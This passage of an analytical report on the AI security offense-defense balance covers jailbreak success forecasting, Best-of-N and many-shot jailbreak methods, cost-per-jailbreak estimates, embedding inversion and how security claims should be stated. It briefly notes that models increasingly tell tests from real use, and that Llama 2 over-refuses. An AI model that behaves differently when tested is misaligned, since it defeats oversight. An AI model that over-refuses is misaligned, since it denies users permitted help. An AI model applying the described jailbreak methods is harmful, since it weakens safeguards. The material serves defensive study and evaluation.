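Lohn also considers attackers who learn. In this model, once an attacker has found a way past a layer, it stays open to them. The expected number of attempts needed to get through all the layers is then about

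N = n(1 − p) / p

If six layers each miss 10% of attacks, an attacker who learns which layer blocked each attempt can beat them one at a time in 54 attempts, while an attacker who has to beat all six at once by luck needs about a million. Developers therefore have good reason not to reveal which layer blocked an attempt.

The defender's best response to a learning attacker is to detect the attempts. If the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, and then removes the attacker and repairs the layers, an attacker who needs 54 attempts has about a 6% chance of finishing undetected. In Lohn's own example, the detection rate is also 5%, but the defender has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is then below 5%. Doubling the detection rate lowers that chance to about one in a hundred million.

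These numbers depend on assumptions that no real system fully meets, but they show why needing only one success doesn't guarantee that the attacker wins. That advantage matters most when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Someone who practices on a downloaded AI model faces no risk of detection, so in Lohn's model that attacker always succeeds eventually.

### How the balance shifts with investment

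Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that the same increase in effort can help attackers at first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone summarize the reasoning. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed. When neither side has searched much, the two are unlikely to have found the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker new openings. But a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who searches thoroughly enough can find nearly all of them.

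A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. The expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

100 × x × (1 − x)

This is 9 when x is 10%, rises to 25 at 50%, and falls back to 9 at 90%. If better AI raises x equally for both sides, it helps the attacker until x reaches 50% and the defender after that.

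The attacker keeps the advantage much longer if one flaw is enough for an attack. With x at 90%, the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is over 99.9%. That chance falls to about 10% only when both sides find 99.9% of the flaws. Thorough searching eventually favors the defender here too, but only when it is almost perfect.

It isn't clear that AI models have a finite list of flaws the way software does. A programmer can fix one bug without changing the rest of the program, but a jailbreak is one of countless possible wordings, and training a model against it may not stop the next. But training can also remove many weaknesses at once, and GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive OpenAI model. If new kinds of attack keep appearing as fast as developers stop the old ones, the later phase that favors defenders may never arrive.

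Murphy and Stone's main objection is that the theory assumes defenders will invest in security. Many companies have spent little on it because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of earning $50,000, for an expected return of $500. A criminal won't attempt it if the labor costs $2,000, but will if an agent can do it for $50, even though the company's defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many such companies to improve their security only after suffering serious damage.

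### When each side gains

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the argument that attackers need to succeed only once, and the second includes the argument that they must get past every defense. Lohn found the subject "too multifaceted for a single answer." The balance can refer to money, damage, political influence or even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords, and one of these can change without the others. Lohn also thought a single verdict wouldn't be very useful, because defenders would want to shift the balance in their favor wherever it stood. It is more useful to ask how AI changes the balance, and for whom.

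Attackers of AI systems gain most from better models when they can practice on a copy of the target that no one can update or monitor, and when the attack depends on planning or language, where greater ability has the clearest effect. They also gain when agents are cheap enough to make neglected systems worth attacking. A company that installs an open-weight chatbot and doesn't maintain it is exposed in all these ways.

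Defenders benefit when they get the stronger model first and have time to fix the flaws it finds. They benefit more if they host the system themselves, can detect and remove attackers, and use safeguards that fail for different reasons. A large developer can meet most of these conditions for prompt injection and jailbreaks, but current models still fail often enough that doing so doesn't guarantee security.

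Progress in generators eventually stops mattering to either side when the attack is limited by the information in a leaked embedding or gradient.

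## Forecasting how long a deployed model stays secure

A deployed model can become less secure without changing, because attackers get better models, better methods and cheaper computing. A claim that a model is secure therefore needs to specify a target (including the safeguards around it), an attacker (including their access, tools and budget) and a date. For example, a model that nobody can jailbreak in March by typing prompts by hand might be jailbroken in September by an agent built on a new open-weight model.

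A frozen target, such as an open-weight chatbot that a company installs and never updates, is the simplest case to forecast because only the attacker changes.

### A worked forecast

To make forecasts from their capability-gap formula, Panfilov and colleagues combined the fits for individual targets into a single median line:

logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

As before, a and t are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores, and success is the share of goals achieved within 25 tries.

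Suppose the target scores 80% and the attacker 62%, which is about what the strongest attacker in the study scored. Their logits are 1.386 and 0.490, a gap of −0.897. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.34, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.34), or about 9%. The third column of the table repeats the calculation for stronger attackers. The last column uses the medians of the individual fits instead (k of about 1.45 and b of 1.23).

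| Attacker's score | Gap | Success, published line | Success, medians of individual fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | −0.90 | 9% | 48% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% | 92% |

Both versions predict that the frozen target becomes much easier to jailbreak as attackers improve, but their estimates of how secure it was to begin with differ. This difference greatly affects the forecast date. If a company is willing to accept a 25% jailbreak success rate, the published line gives it until attackers score 77%, while the other medians give it only until attackers score 45%.

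The best evidence that such a curve can predict new results comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who fitted one only to Qwen2.5 targets. It closely matched the success rates against reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which they had left out of the fit. That tested the curve on new targets, but to test the forecast for a frozen target, someone would have to fit the curve, wait for stronger attacker models and check the prediction against their results.

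### Human testers against stronger models

The same curve predicts that people will succeed less often at jailbreaking new models, because their ability stays about the same while the target's score rises. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human tester by an assumed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. On the published curve, that tester would achieve 64% of the goals against a target scoring 80%, 30% against one scoring 90%, 11% at 95% and less than 1% at 99%.

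An exam score is a crude way to represent a human tester. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that human testers, unlike the automated attacks in their study, keep learning and can apply a trick that worked for one goal to another. People can also use AI models to help them, so their effective ability can change.

The prediction also assumes that more capable targets are harder to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found little sign of this. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how well they resisted human-written attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands an encoding or language that a weaker monitoring model can't read. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much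 effort developers put into them.

Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship, but only after leaving out four models with unusually strong safety training. The institute also used a fixed collection of attacks, so its result doesn't show how well people would do if they could adapt their attacks to each target. Even so, a developer shouldn't count on greater capability alone to make its next model harder for people to jailbreak.

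### What can break the forecast

The formula becomes unreliable when models score near the top of the test. Raising a target's score from 97% to 99% cuts the attacker's predicted odds of success to about a seventh. If 2% of the test's official answers were wrong, those errors could account for the two-point difference in scores.

A model trained specifically to attack other models, like Microsoft's, can be far better at it than its benchmark score implies, so someone tracking only the benchmark would miss the improvement.

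New attack methods can have a similar effect without any change to the attacking model. In development, RedDarwin's revisions of published jailbreaks raised the odds of success about fourfold. On the published line, an evenly matched attacker would have to improve from 80% to about 90% on MMLU-Pro to gain as much. Benchmark trends can't be used to predict when the next improvement in methods will come.

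Safety training can also make a model harder to attack than forecast, as it did for the early Llama models. Panfilov and colleagues suggest this may be because Llama 2 tends to refuse too much and Llama 3 appears to have had adversarial training. That training may have protected Llama 3 mainly against the kinds of attack used in their study.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing several attackers on its own model and fitting k and b to the results. This measures the effect of the model's safety training directly, but it can't account for attack methods that don't exist yet.

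### Success over repeated tries

The capability-gap formula assumes 25 tries, but an attacker with a downloaded model can make millions. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied how success grows with the number of tries, using a very simple attack. A program repeats a harmful request with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitalization, until one version works or the tries run out. They found that the share of requests achieved, S, roughly follows a power law in the number of tries, N:

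−ln(S) = c × N^(−α)

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The corresponding values of −ln(S) are 0.89 and 0.25, which give an α of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries cuts −ln(S) roughly in half. The curve through these points gives success rates of 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. The success rate grows this slowly because the easy requests succeed early and only the difficult ones remain.

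Hughes and colleagues tested the law as a forecasting tool by fitting it to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the results at 7,200 or 10,000. Across several models and text, image and audio attacks, the predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best, which is more dangerous for a developer than predictions that are too high.

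In later work, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law. It also argues that the apparent switch to faster growth that earlier researchers reported at high N could come from the limited size of the datasets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) finds that some requests succeeded on nearly every try while many others never succeeded in 100 tries. A standard forecasting model, which assumes that the chances of success follow one smooth distribution, couldn't represent this split. It still fitted badly after the researchers added a separate group of requests that can never succeed.

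After 100 failed tries, a forecaster can't tell whether a request is impossible or merely difficult. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per try has about a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, yet it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues' results give some support to forecasts for ten times as many tries as the test used, but a forecast for a thousand times as many depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes about the requests that never succeeded.

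Each of these curves also describes a single attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples, the number of tries needed to succeed on 74% of the requests fell from 6,000 to 274. A forecast fitted to the original attack would have greatly overestimated how many tries the combined attack needed.

### Predicting failures that testing hasn't seen

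A developer may also want to know whether any of the many requests its model receives will produce a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from a much smaller test, even when every answer in that test is safe.

Their method measures the probability of a harmful answer to each test request, instead of recording only whether one appeared. It then looks at how the probability for the riskiest request grows as the test gets larger. If Q(n) is roughly the probability for the riskiest of n requests, the forecast uses

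−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 will have about a one-in-60 chance. The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in the test, but could still forecast a serious problem after release.

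Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on two Claude models and the base models behind them, using requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

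The method suits developers better than outsiders because most of the experiments calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which a hosted service may not reveal. Jones and colleagues also assume that real users will send the same kinds of requests as those in the test and that attackers won't adapt, so the forecast covers only the effect of more requests.

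### How quickly attackers catch up

To predict when attackers will have a model that reaches the capability threshold, a developer can use the lag between the best hosted models and comparable open-weight ones as a rough guide. Most recent estimates put this lag between four and ten months, depending on the benchmark. If a hosted model reaches the threshold today, the developer of a frozen target should expect attackers to be able to run an equally capable model privately within a year.

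The lag isn't constant, even within one field. AISI found a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks that involve many steps. It warns that these results don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a preliminary joint assessment, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A company that relied on the average lag could easily be wrong by several months.

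Falling costs help attackers even when no stronger model appears. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In AISI's tests, on hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

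If an attacker's total cost per try fell 13-fold over the next year, a budget that buys 100 tries today would then buy 1,300. On the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that would raise the share of requests on which the attack succeeds from 41% to about 65%.

This is probably too pessimistic for a frozen target. Some of the fall in cost comes from smaller models matching the scores of larger ones, which lowers the cost of running the attacker's model but not the target. Someone attacking a downloaded model still has to run that model for every try. The full saving applies only to work done by the attacker's own model, such as writing prompts and judging replies.

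### Hours and dollars needed for a jailbreak

The success rate of one chosen attack doesn't show how hard it would be to find another that works. UK AISI measures that difficulty more directly by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested.

In its best-known comparison, the institute tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Once found, both jailbreaks worked about equally well.

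This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also covers one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

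Expert hours measure only the work of finding a jailbreak. If one expert spends seven hours on an attack and publishes it, the next person may need only a few minutes to use it. An AI agent may also do the experts' work at a different cost, so a forecast based on human hours could quickly become outdated.

An estimate in dollars can include both labor and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker must spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest subject cost $24.

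The attacks FAR.AI tested failed below $14,000, but a cheaper attack it didn't try might work. The figure also applies only to the most closely guarded subjects. The coding agents in the RedDarwin study jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every goal they tried. The two results are compatible because a method that works for one request may fail for the next, and because safeguards vary so much by subject.

Successive models can score considerably better on a developer's own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a measure of how hard the tests were to write, we can't tell from these percentages how much longer an attacker would need to find a new jailbreak.

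### Systems that can change and data that can't

A forecast for a frozen model is usually too pessimistic for a hosted one, because the developer can respond to attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. How long a hosted model stays vulnerable therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer learns about the jailbreak.

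A company can't secure an embedding, gradient or recording that has already leaked. It can delete its own copy and protect new data, but each new generator gives whoever holds the leaked copy another chance to use it.

Elaasar and Lopes' attack on commercial text embeddings may have a lot of room for improvement. It recovered nearly half of the health-related instructions exactly, using a method from 2023 and two language models of only 220 million parameters each. Training both models to attack OpenAI's embeddings took about 61 hours on five graphics cards. Someone who stole the same embeddings could use a much larger model and try many more corrections.

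The attack depends on continued access to the embedding model, because the attacker has to embed each new guess. A provider could make the attack harder by retiring the model, unless the model is open-weight or the attacker has already collected enough pairs of text and embedding to train a substitute.

Voice recordings carry a different long-term risk. Even if a recording is clear and needs no reconstruction, a later voice generator might use it to imitate the speaker more convincingly. A better generator might also make a muffled recording sound clear, but it would have to guess any words that the sound doesn't determine.

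For leaked data, estimating what the data could ever reveal is more useful than predicting when the next good attack will appear. Attacks may eventually recover any information the data contains, but no more. A company storing embeddings of medical notes should therefore consider whether the notes will still be sensitive in twenty years, as well as whether current attacks can read them. If the notes will still be sensitive, a lasting protection such as differential privacy has to be in place before the leak.

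### What a security claim should say

Developers have no common format for security claims. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Anthropic has published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, along with a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's filters are and aren't designed to stop. The list is useful because a filter hasn't failed if it lets through something it was never meant to block.

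Anthropic writes of Fable 5.1 that "we have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak." To interpret a claim like this, a reader needs to know who searched, what tools they had and how long they spent.

A more informative claim might read like this invented example: "On December 1, 2026, we tested version 4.2 with all its filters on. Attackers could send messages but not see inside the model. They used the best open-weight model available, trained to write jailbreaks, and had 1,000 tries and $500 for each goal. Two specialists judged that the attackers got usable instructions for 3 of 100 requests about biological weapons." Someone could repeat that test or work out which change would make it obsolete. The claim should also include how often the system refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass.

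Testers should attack the system that customers use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend a new test whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model appears. A new attack method or a change to the target, such as a new tool or a different filter, should also prompt one. Each retest needs both old and new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked and also ran its latest automated attackers.

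Claims should also have an expiry date in case none of these events occurs or no one notices them. The date could be when the tested budget will buy ten times as many tries, since Hughes and colleagues tested their forecasts about that far. If costs fall 13-fold per year, that takes about 11 months. The lag for open-weight models may call for an earlier date. If an open-weight model fails a retest and its developer no longer updates it, the company running it has to add outside safeguards or replace it.
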